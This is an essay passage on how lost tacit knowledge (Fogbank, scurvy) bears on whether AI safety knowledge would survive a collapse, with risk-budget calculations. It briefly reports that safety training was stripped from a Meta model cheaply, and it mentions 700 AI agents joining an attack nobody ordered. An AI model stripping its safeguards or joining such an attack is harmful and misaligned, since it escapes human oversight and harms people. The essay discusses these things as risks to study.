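It is hard to say how much of the Soviet delay came from missing skill, since producing plutonium in a country ruined by war was also a huge task, and four years is not very long. The case suggests that a large state with good scientists can recover lost tacit knowledge within years if it wants to badly enough. Mackenzie and Spinardi also say that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

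That last point is the most worrying for AI. Knowing how to make a system safe is more like the experienced designer's skill than the physics in the textbook, and people without that skill may still be able to build the crude version.

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one of several changes that make disarmament hard to reverse. A country would also have to dismantle the materials and institutions behind its weapons, and people would have to see the weapons differently. A collapse would destroy the materials, institutions and skills behind AI all at once, but people might still see AI as a source of wealth and power, which would give them a reason to rebuild the rest.

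### The case of Fogbank

The United States has already had to relearn how to make part of its own arsenal. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. It needed a fresh supply of a secret material code-named Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant was still standing.

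NNSA recognized the problem at the start and sensibly planned to build a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, use the pilot plant for experiments in the meantime, and look for a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, NNSA temporarily moved the pilot plant's funding to other programmes, and it put off work on the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. A review of an earlier warhead programme had warned NNSA against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

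In March 2007, NNSA found problems with the final batches. The first refurbished warhead was finished a year late, in September 2008, and GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. That was split about equally among fixing production, the substitute, and keeping the assembly plant ready during the delay.

The new material was, surprisingly, too pure. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on an article from Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, engineers had reconstructed the process from old records, but the warhead needed the impurities in the original material to work properly. They had to change the process to make the new Fogbank equally impure. The original workers presumably never knew that the impurities mattered, in which case they could not have written it down, however good their records were.

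Some dispute that Fogbank is a case of lost knowledge. An NNSA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times, in *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, that the department had not lost its crucial skills. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that GAO had found terrible management, not a lack of expertise. That is a fair account of why the warhead was late, but GAO also says that NNSA lacked the knowledge and expertise to make Fogbank when it started. Good management could only have helped it recover from a loss that had already happened. In a reply the Center published, NNSA said that it had solved every problem and that the new material was at least as good as the old.

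The loss was reversible, but recovering one material took eight years in the richest country in the world, which still had its laboratories, some of its records and a pilot plant. Secrecy probably made the job harder, because few people had ever known the process. Trade secrets have a similar effect in AI, since a method that only one company knows may be lost with it.

Better records exist for other parts of the arsenal. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes in a Denver vault, full of laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and drawings made from 1952 to 1989 at Rocky Flats, the plant that produced the plutonium cores for most of the present stockpile. The weapons laboratories are still concerned with preserving such knowledge, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) has devoted an issue of its magazine to it. The working notes of AI researchers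 are mostly messages and files on company servers, which would be lost soon after the power failed unless somebody had copied them.

### How the Royal Navy lost the cure for scurvy

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind took twelve sailors with scurvy, divided them into pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy did not act on this until 1795, when it began giving its crews lemon juice, and the disease almost disappeared from its ships.

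Nobody knew why lemon juice prevented scurvy, and many doctors thought it was the acid. In the 1860s, the Royal Navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, which are more acidic but contain much less vitamin C, and handling and storage destroyed a lot of it. Steamships had made voyages so short that few sailors went without fresh food long enough to fall ill, so for years nobody noticed that the juice had stopped working.

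A British Arctic expedition of 1875–76 suffered badly from scurvy although its ships carried lime juice. Doctors lost confidence in citrus, and some came to believe that tainted meat caused the disease. Scurvy broke out again on Robert Scott's first Antarctic expedition, which set out in 1901. In 1918, tests at the Lister Institute in London finally showed that lime juice was about a quarter as potent against scurvy as lemon juice.

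The Navy lost its cure for scurvy even though libraries still had copies of Lind's book. Its doctors kept the rule of giving sailors citrus juice but didn't understand why it worked, so they couldn't tell which changes were harmless. Attempts to make Fogbank again went wrong in much the same way.

AI safety today consists largely of rules of thumb. Developers know that certain kinds of training usually make a certain kind of model behave well, but they often can't say exactly why. A rebuilt society might have very little digital text and train its first large systems on something else, such as controlling factory machines. The inherited rules might then fail, and the inherited tests might not detect the failure.

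### Whether anyone could use the books

Most AI safety research exists only as computer files. Like model weights, these files would last only as long as people kept copying them to new devices. Ten thousand papers of 2 megabytes each would take up 20 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone, but after a severe collapse there would be no new phones for a long time.

Printed papers would last much longer, but people would have to think them worth keeping. A scribe in Constantinople copied several works by the Greek mathematician Archimedes in the 10th century. In 1229, somebody scraped off the text and reused the parchment for a prayer book, and scholars did not read the original text until 1906. A paper on controlling AI would be even less useful to a farming village than Archimedes was to a monastery, and the village would have to keep it dry for generations before anybody could test its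 claims.

Surviving researchers could teach the ideas, but nobody could practise training AI systems without computers. Unless computing came back within a working lifetime, the last people with practical skill would die before they could pass it on.

### Whether capability would outlast safety

If copies of a trained model survived, people could have AI that nobody alive knew how to train or correct. The weights contain the model's abilities, but many safeguards are outside them. Companies use their own computers to run the programs that block harmful requests and to store the records that staff check for misuse. Even the safety training inside the weights is easy to undo. Simon Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed most of it from a large model that Meta had released, using one chip and less than $200.

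A few old models on failing servers would probably not do much harm. The greater danger would come later, when people had chip factories again and wanted to train more powerful models. By then they might have had decades of good experience with obedient old models and little reason to suspect that larger ones would behave differently.

The gap between knowing how to build dangerous AI and knowing how to control it matters most. Suppose a society that inherited nothing would need 60 years of research to build dangerous AI and 70 to learn to control it, leaving 10 years with AI it could not control. If old books saved it 40 years on both, the gap would come sooner but still last 10 years. If they saved 40 years on building AI and 10 on controlling it, dangerous AI would arrive after 20 years and control after 60, a gap of 40 years. A society that had lost everything would then be safer than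 one that had lost only the safety research.

AI technology may survive better than work on AI safety, because people make more copies of things that are useful or profitable. Meta said in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models a billion times. Most of those downloads were probably automatic, but no work on AI safety has been copied nearly as many times.

However, there is a fairly strong case that knowledge of AI's dangers could survive alongside knowledge of how to build it. Safety papers are no harder to store than capability papers, and they are much smaller than a model. Both subjects also have printed textbooks. *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, explains how to build neural networks, and Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) covers the dangers of AI. Anyone who set out to save the first kind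 of book could also save the second.

Some safety methods would also return because they make AI more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Any society that wanted helpful machines would have commercial reasons to rediscover this method, but much less reason to rediscover ways of finding hidden goals in a machine that already seemed helpful.

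A surviving language model could preserve knowledge of AI safety. Developers train these models on a large share of the public internet, which includes most published work on the subject, so survivors could ask one to explain it. Copies of a well-behaved model would also behave well. But models make mistakes, and survivors would have few ways of checking the answers. If the model had a hidden flaw, they would be relying for safety advice on a system that might itself be dangerous.

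### Whether a warning alone would help

The simplest piece of knowledge, that advanced AI is dangerous, is the most likely to last. It could survive without technical papers because ordinary libraries and bookshops carry popular books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). If people believed that AI had caused the collapse, they would also tell their children. They could pass on the warning without understanding the technical reasons for it, just as most of us know that mercury is poisonous without being able to explain how it damages nerves.

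Villagers on the north-east coast of Japan have put up hundreds of stones to commemorate past tsunamis. The inscription on one in the hamlet of Aneyoshi warns people not to build their homes below it. The residents obeyed, and the tsunami of 2011 stopped about 100 metres short of the stone. Other towns had similar stones but built on the low ground anyway. The Aneyoshi warning worked without any explanation of earthquakes because it showed people exactly where the danger began.

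Nobody could yet write an equally clear instruction about AI. We don't know how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous, and "never build computers" would require people to give up far more than moving uphill would. A vague warning might still help if it made developers test more carefully or gave nervous engineers something to cite.

A surviving warning about AI might also tempt people. In the early 1990s, Sandia National Laboratories asked experts how to mark a nuclear waste site in New Mexico so that people would stay away for 10,000 years. The experts worried that any impressive marker might make people curious about what lay underneath. Similarly, a story about machines so powerful that they ended a civilization could frighten some rulers and make others want to build such machines.

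### What people have tried to preserve

The largest collection of software meant to outlast us is probably the GitHub Arctic Code Vault. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, took a snapshot of its active public projects on February 2, 2020, and stored about 21 terabytes of it on film in a former coal mine on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen. The film should last between 500 and 1,000 years. The reels include a guide readable with a magnifying glass, but using most of the code would require scanners and computers.

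TensorFlow and PyTorch, the main programs for building neural networks, were public GitHub projects at the time. OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months later, and most research on controlling large language models is even more recent. The vault therefore preserves many of the tools for making AI but very little of what people have since learned about making it safe. This is a real, though unintended, example of the uneven loss described above.

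Other projects have tried to preserve general knowledge. The Long Now Foundation's Manual for Civilization is a collection of books that might help people rebuild. Memory of Mankind, an Austrian project, stores texts on ceramic tablets in a salt mine at Hallstatt. In 2019 the Arch Mission Foundation sent a miniature library etched in nickel, including much of the English Wikipedia, to the Moon on an Israeli spacecraft that crashed on landing. Wikipedia had articles on the risks of AI by then, so the library may include a short introduction to the subject, but survivors could not reach it. None of these projects seems to have made AI safety a priority.

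Much of the moral writing that OscarD would put into disaster-proof libraries is less likely to be lost than research on AI. Millions of printed books contain the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or the works of John Stuart Mill, and some would survive almost any collapse. Getting people to act on these ideas would be harder than preserving them, as the long history of slavery in Christian countries shows.

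An archive of AI safety research would be cheap by comparison. Three hundred papers of 30 pages each come to 9,000 pages. At five cents a page, a set would cost about $450, and a hundred sets about $45,000, plus binding and storage. Sets printed on acid-free paper could last for centuries in a dry place. The compilers would also need to include textbooks that start from school mathematics, because research papers are written for readers who already know the field.

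The Fogbank and scurvy cases suggest that such an archive should include reasons as well as methods, and clearly mark where nobody knows the reason. It should also describe failures. A reader in 2250 might have no use for the settings of a 2026 training run, but could learn much from an account of 700 AI agents joining an attack that nobody had ordered.

The archive would carry some risk, because safety papers describe AI systems in ways that help readers build them. This would matter little if readers already had textbooks on how to build AI, but more if the archive was the only account of AI to survive. The compilers could reduce the risk by leaving out engineering details, although some of those details might turn out to be essential in ways nobody had recognized, as impurities were in making Fogbank.

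## What a worse or better restart does to risk estimates

How much democracy, trust and safety knowledge survivors keep affects a risk estimate because it changes both a rebuilt civilization's chance of getting through the AI transition and how good its future is if it does.

Let s be the chance that humanity recovers after a collapse. Let a be the chance that our own civilization gets through the AI transition without an existential catastrophe, and v the value of the future if it does. Let a′ and v′ be the same quantities for the rebuilt civilization. If a failed transition leaves a future worth nothing, our future is worth av on average and the rebuilt one a′v′, so

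r = a′v′ / (av)

A collapse leaves s × r of the future's expected value, so it destroys 1 − s × r of it. Its entry in a risk budget is that loss times the chance of collapse.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers below are only illustrations. If recovery is 99% likely and restores everything, r is 1 and a collapse reduces the future's expected value by 1%. Now suppose a is 0.9, a′ is 0.8 and v′ is 0.9v. Then r is 0.72/0.9, or 0.8, and the loss is about 21%. That is about twenty times larger, even though the rebuilt civilization still has an 80% chance of handling AI well and a future 90% as good if it does. If a collapse has a 5% chance of happening, its entry in a risk estimate rises from 0.05% to about 1%.

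| Illustrative case | s | a | a′ | v′/v | r | Share of future lost | Entry at a 5% chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery restores everything | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Somewhat worse restart | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 21% | 1.0% |
| Much worse restart | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 58% | 2.9% |
| Poor prospects now, better ones later | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 7% gain | −0.35% |

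The value of s matters most to people who expect a good restart. In a note to *What We Owe the Future*, which *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* quotes, MacAskill put the chance of recovering from a severe catastrophe at 95% or more, or below 90% if we had used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. Lowering s from 99% to 95% raises the loss from 1% to 5% if r is 1, but only from 21% to 24% if r is 0.8.

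The formula also simplifies what happens when an AI transition fails. If a failed transition left a future worth a fifth of v in either world, r in the second case would be 0.83 instead of 0.8. The formula leaves out the deaths in the collapse too, which is reasonable only if the future is very long.

### Next to Ord's figures

*The Precipice* puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. A 1% risk from collapse would be a tenth of Ord's figure for AI, less than a third of his figure for engineered pandemics, and ten times his figure for nuclear war. Adding it would barely change his total of about 1 in 6. (The second case in the table uses his AI figure, since a is 0.9.)

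According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord warned that his estimates are meant only to be the right order of magnitude. A tenfold change is large enough to show up even in estimates that rough. If most of the 1% came from nuclear war, the nuclear risk would rise from a hundredth of the AI risk to about a tenth.

This assumes that Ord had not already counted the harm of a bad restart, and his own explanation suggests that he mostly hadn't. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he said he had not rated nuclear war higher partly because scientists know of no way that today's arsenals could cause extinction, and partly because nobody had "a solid story about how it could permanently end civilisation". A war followed by a full industrial recovery under worse governments would neither cause extinction nor permanently end civilisation.

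Ord gave no new numbers in that talk, explaining that he had rounded the originals, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had moved that far. But he said the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026. A foundation that had provided about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace had also stopped funding it. He called the changes in pandemic and AI risk mixed.

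The 5% chance of collapse also needs checking. *Fruit-picking* cites one set of published estimates that puts the chance of nuclear war at between 0.02% and 0.38% a year, or between 2% and 32% over a century. If, again for illustration, one such war in five led to a worldwide collapse, the chance of collapse from nuclear war over the century would be between 0.4% and 6%. Five per cent is near the top of this range, although some estimates of the risk of war are higher and other hazards would add to the chance of collapse.

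The formula also applies only to a collapse that comes before the AI transition. According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord's median date for AI capable of taking over the world, or of at least doubling the pace of science, is 2038. Over the 12 years until then, the same assumptions give a chance of collapse of at most 0.9%, and an entry of at most 0.2%. But Ord's 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred, so he can't rule out the calculation over a longer period. Someone confident that AI will arrive soon has less reason to worry about a collapse beforehand, unless the race to build it makes war more likely.

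However bad the restart, the entry can't exceed the chance of collapse, because a collapse can't destroy more than the whole future. A 5% chance of collapse therefore limits the entry to 5%, half of Ord's figure for AI. Someone who thinks, as Tomasik does, that a rebuilt future could be worse than no future would not accept this limit. If a collapse destroyed 21% of the future's value, the chance of collapse would have to be about 48% for the entry to match Ord's 10% for AI. A few people put it that high, including the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave a 50% chance of civilization collapsing by 2100, as *High risk, low reward* reports. For most others, allowing for a worse restart narrows the gap between collapse and AI but doesn't close it.

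### Beckstead's comparison with extinction

In his GiveWell post, Beckstead guesses that disasters with survivors threaten the long-term future about as much as extinction does. He is comparing disasters of the same kind and leaving AI aside. By the formula, if a collapse means losing 21% of the future, his guess holds when collapses are about five times as likely as extinctions. If it means losing only 1%, they have to be a hundred times as likely.

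A ratio of five seems modest for nuclear war, which Beckstead thinks is much more likely to cause extreme disruption than extinction. But his conclusion also covers disasters much milder than a collapse. If one of those reduced the value of the future by only 2%, it would have to be fifty times as likely as extinction to matter as much. Natural pandemics may well be that much more likely to cause a milder disaster than extinction. This is harder to believe of engineered pandemics, and Beckstead gives no ratio.

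He set AI aside because he thought extinction caused by a very powerful AI with the wrong goals might be about as likely as a lesser disaster, such as a government using AI to upset the balance of power. If the two were equally likely and the lesser one caused a 21% loss, extinction would matter nearly five times as much.

Shulman replied that the word "extinction" should be used more carefully in this case. An AI could kill every human and still run a technological civilization. The loss would then depend on how much less valuable that civilization was than the one we might have had. This is much like comparing our future with that of a rebuilt civilization.

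Beckstead wrote that the Open Philanthropy Project might substantially change its approach to catastrophic risks if he and his colleagues changed their minds about this comparison. He also mentioned reasons for working on milder disasters that hold whatever the value of r. Milder disasters are easier to plan for and to win support for, and people may be wrong to judge everything by its effect on the very long-term future.

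### If our own chances are poor

The last row of the table shows the result for someone pessimistic about the present. They give our civilization a 50% chance of getting through the AI transition and a rebuilt one a 60% chance, and they expect the rebuilt future to be a tenth less valuable. Then r is (0.6 × 0.9)/0.5, or 1.08. Even with a 1% chance of never recovering, a collapse would raise the expected value of the long-term future by about 7%.

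Someone who held these views shouldn't count a collapse as a loss to the long-term future. Extinction would still end that future, so these views would give them more reason to concentrate on disasters that leave no survivors.

But pessimism about the present doesn't raise r by itself. Suppose a is 0.5 because advanced AI is very hard to control. The rebuilt civilization would face the same difficulty, so a′ would probably also be about 0.5. With v′ still at 0.9v, r is 0.9 and the loss from a collapse is about 11%. For r to exceed 1, a must be low because of something about our time that a restart would change, such as a race between two particular countries.

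The higher a is, the less room a′ has to exceed it. If v′ is 0.9v, a′ must be about 1.11 times a for the rebuilt civilization to break even. The break-even a′ is therefore about 56% for someone who puts a at 50%, but 100% for someone who puts a at 90%.

The 7% gain is also fragile, since lowering a′ from 0.6 to 0.55 turns it into a 2% loss, and few people could claim to know a′ that precisely. The calculation does not support causing a collapse or letting one happen. It leaves out billions of deaths, and raising our own chances from 50% to 54%, for example by slowing AI development, would produce a slightly larger gain.

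### Collapsing more than once

A rebuilt civilization could collapse too. Suppose that each civilization gets through the AI transition with chance a, collapses before it with chance c, and otherwise fails for good. After a collapse, humanity recovers with chance s and faces the same odds again. If P is the chance that some civilization eventually gets through, then P = a + c × s × P, which gives

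P = a / (1 − cs)

With a = 0.7, c = 0.2 and s = 0.9, P is about 0.85. With a = 0.5, c = 0.3 and the same s, it is about 0.68.

P is higher than a in both cases because humanity can recover from a collapse, but a collapse still lowers its chance of getting through. In the first case, a civilization that avoids collapse gets through with a chance of 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. After a collapse, humanity's chance is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. That is a relative drop of about 12%, even though every civilization has the same prospects. Ten points of the 12% come from the chance of never recovering, and the rest from the chance of collapsing again.

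Prospects might also get worse after each collapse. If a fell by 0.1 each time, P in the first case would drop only from 0.85 to 0.83, because few histories include a third civilization. P would drop much more if collapses were common.

*Fruit-picking*, by a forum user called Arepo, argues that they might be common and that each civilization would have a harder time than the last. Arepo compares resources to a very tall apple tree. Each civilization picks the fruit it can reach, so the next one needs longer ladders from the start. Some resources, such as fossil fuels, are gone once used, while others, such as metals and phosphorus, end up scattered so thinly that collecting them takes far more work.

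The essay defines success as humanity settling other stars for much of the time the universe remains habitable. A civilization must first survive a "time of perils", which starts when it can destroy itself and ends when it can spread beyond Earth. If the annual risk of collapse is constant, the chance of success is (1 − annual risk) raised to the power of the period's length in years. Our period began in 1945, so we have survived about 80 years of it. Arepo then multiplies the length of the period by a "friction" factor for each new civilization.

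| Annual risk and length of the period | Ours, 80 years in | Next, no friction | Next, 1.4 times as long | Next, 4 times as long | Next, 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 120 years | 96% | 89% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.3%, 155 years | 80% | 63% | 52% | 16% | about 0 |
| 1.6%, 120 years | 52% | 14% | 6% | about 0 | about 0 |

The essay gives all these figures except the column with no friction, which follows from its formula. That column shows how much of the loss is unrelated to resources. In the middle row, a collapse cuts the chance of success from 80% to 63%, a loss of about a fifth, because the next civilization has to live through the first 80 years again. In the bottom row, the loss is nearly three-quarters. Friction increases the loss. With friction of 16, a collapse is about 85% as bad as extinction even in the optimistic top row.

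Arepo says the inputs are rough. The 120 years is double Elon Musk's estimate of the time it would take to build a Mars colony, and the highest annual risk is based on three close calls. For the Cuban missile crisis, Arepo uses the low end of Kennedy's estimate, a one in three chance of war. During the same crisis, one of three officers on a Soviet submarine refused to agree to a nuclear launch. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to report what looked like an American attack. Arepo guesses that the chances of escaping war were about 67%, 70% and 75%, which multiply to 35%. Spread over 80 years, that is a risk of 1.3% a year, which Arepo raises to 1.6% to allow for other near misses and other weapons.

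The 1.6% figure is more than four times the top of the 0.02% to 0.38% range, although the essay also cites a study by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler that estimates the risk of nuclear war at 1% to 2% a year. Arepo's method relies heavily on Kennedy's guess, and a nuclear war needn't cause a worldwide collapse, so the 1.6% row is better read as a worst case.

Michael Dickens, who raised the most detailed objections in the comments, pointed out that the apple tree analogy explains why it would be hard to rebuild the ladders, but not why life should stay hard once people have them again. Arepo agreed and said that a later version might fix this. The objection is a serious problem for the friction factor, which lengthens the dangerous period after recovery. A civilization with nuclear reactors and solar panels might be short of oil and still reach other planets as fast as ours. Arepo's case would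 require energy and metals to stay expensive even for advanced societies.

Dickens also noticed that the equation and the parable support different arguments. The equation's losses come mainly from long exposure to danger, which someone could accept without believing that scarcity matters much. He thought extinction was still more important than collapse, and doubted that other disasters would outweigh AI even if AGI was well over a decade away. He asked for an explicit model.

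Arepo roughly calculated that a 1% to 2% annual risk of collapse adds up to 20% to 35% over 10 to 20 years. If a collapse cuts the chance of success by a tenth or more, Arepo concluded, it is a bigger threat than cautious people think AI is, but a smaller one than the most worried people think AI is. The 20% should be about 10%, the total risk from 1% a year for ten years. With that correction and a cut of exactly a tenth, the expected loss is between 1% and 3%, well below Ord's 10% for AI.

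Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, suggested that the annual risk might depend on friction. A society short of resources might have to live more carefully, which could make it less likely to destroy itself. Or the risk might be higher, because leftover nuclear weapons might still work in a world that had not yet learned to live with them. Arepo preferred to treat friction and annual risk as independent at the start.

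The essay says its argument is irrelevant if AGI arrives within about a decade, would kill everyone if it went wrong, and would solve our other problems if it went well. It also assumes that life would be equally good in every civilization that succeeds, so it gives a reason for a′ to be lower than a but leaves v′ equal to v. Any decline in values would be an additional loss.

### If the danger never ends

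These calculations all assume that a civilization that survives its dangerous period has a very long and fairly safe future. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that this follows from the evidence people usually give for worrying about existential risk.

His *High risk, low reward* starts with a world that faces the same risk of extinction every century. The expected future is worth only four times as much as one century if that risk is 20%, and nearly a thousand times as much if it is 0.1%. Suppose we halve the risk for this century alone. At 20%, that adds ten percentage points to our chance of surviving the century, and survival is worth five centuries, counting this one, so the gain is half a century. At 2%, it adds one percentage point and survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again half a century. A more dangerous world therefore doesn't make reducing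 the risk more valuable, and no reduction confined to this century can be worth more than one century.

Thorstad then considers a time of perils that eventually ends. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. They should do almost anything to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

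Thorstad's models contain no collapse followed by recovery, but they can be extended to include one. Suppose rebuilding takes two centuries that have no value in themselves, and the 20% risk per century continues throughout. Humanity then has a 64% chance of getting back to where it was, so the collapse removes 36% of its expected future. In the world where the risk never falls, that is 36% of four centuries, or about 1.4 centuries. In the world where the risk falls after two dangerous centuries, it is 36% of about 640 centuries, or about 230 centuries, which is roughly 160 times as much.

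So Thorstad's challenge mostly doesn't change r, but it changes how much r matters compared with the billions of deaths in the collapse. If the danger will last, those deaths are a large part of the total loss, and it matters much less whether the rebuilt civilization is a little better or worse.

Thorstad (2023) makes the same point about a single hazard in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He starts from a published estimate that a $250 billion programme to cut biological risk by 1% would cost between 13 cents and $5 for each year of life saved. If humanity also faces a total risk of 20% a century, many of the people saved from plague would have been lost to something else, and the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. He estimates that the best global health work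 costs about $100 per year of life saved. Preventing a nuclear war would be worth less for the same reason, since the people saved would still have to get through the AI transition.

The paper also questions how many future people there will be. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only about 20 to 30 billion more people will be born if birth rates settle at the levels it considers. A war that killed eight billion would then be a large loss relative to the whole future population, and Parfit's step from killing 99% of people to killing 100% would no longer dwarf the step from peace to killing 99%. Thorstad notes that, on such projections, the effect of wars and famines on the number of future lives could be within one or two orders of magnitude of the effect of extinction. Projections over many centuries are very uncertain,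 though, and a rebuilt farming society might have much larger families than ours.

According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), Thorstad doesn't conclude that people should ignore these dangers. He thinks the huge value people place on preventing them depends on the danger falling soon, and he finds the usual reasons for expecting that weak. Humanity might grow wiser, but uniting the world's largest countries would increase their concern for everyone's safety at most about twentyfold, and he thinks the argument needs far more. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but the economic model behind that hope treats consumption as the source of the danger, while the people most worried about extinction blame new technology.

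He sets aside one other argument, that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilization under the control of something able to manage its risks. This is the most important of the three for a rebuilt civilization, because the formula already treats the AI transition as the last great danger. If AI does bring lasting safety, v is enormous, and even a small difference between a and a′ is worth many centuries. But the same lasting control could make a harsh society's values permanent, leaving the rebuilt world safe but v′ possibly still low.
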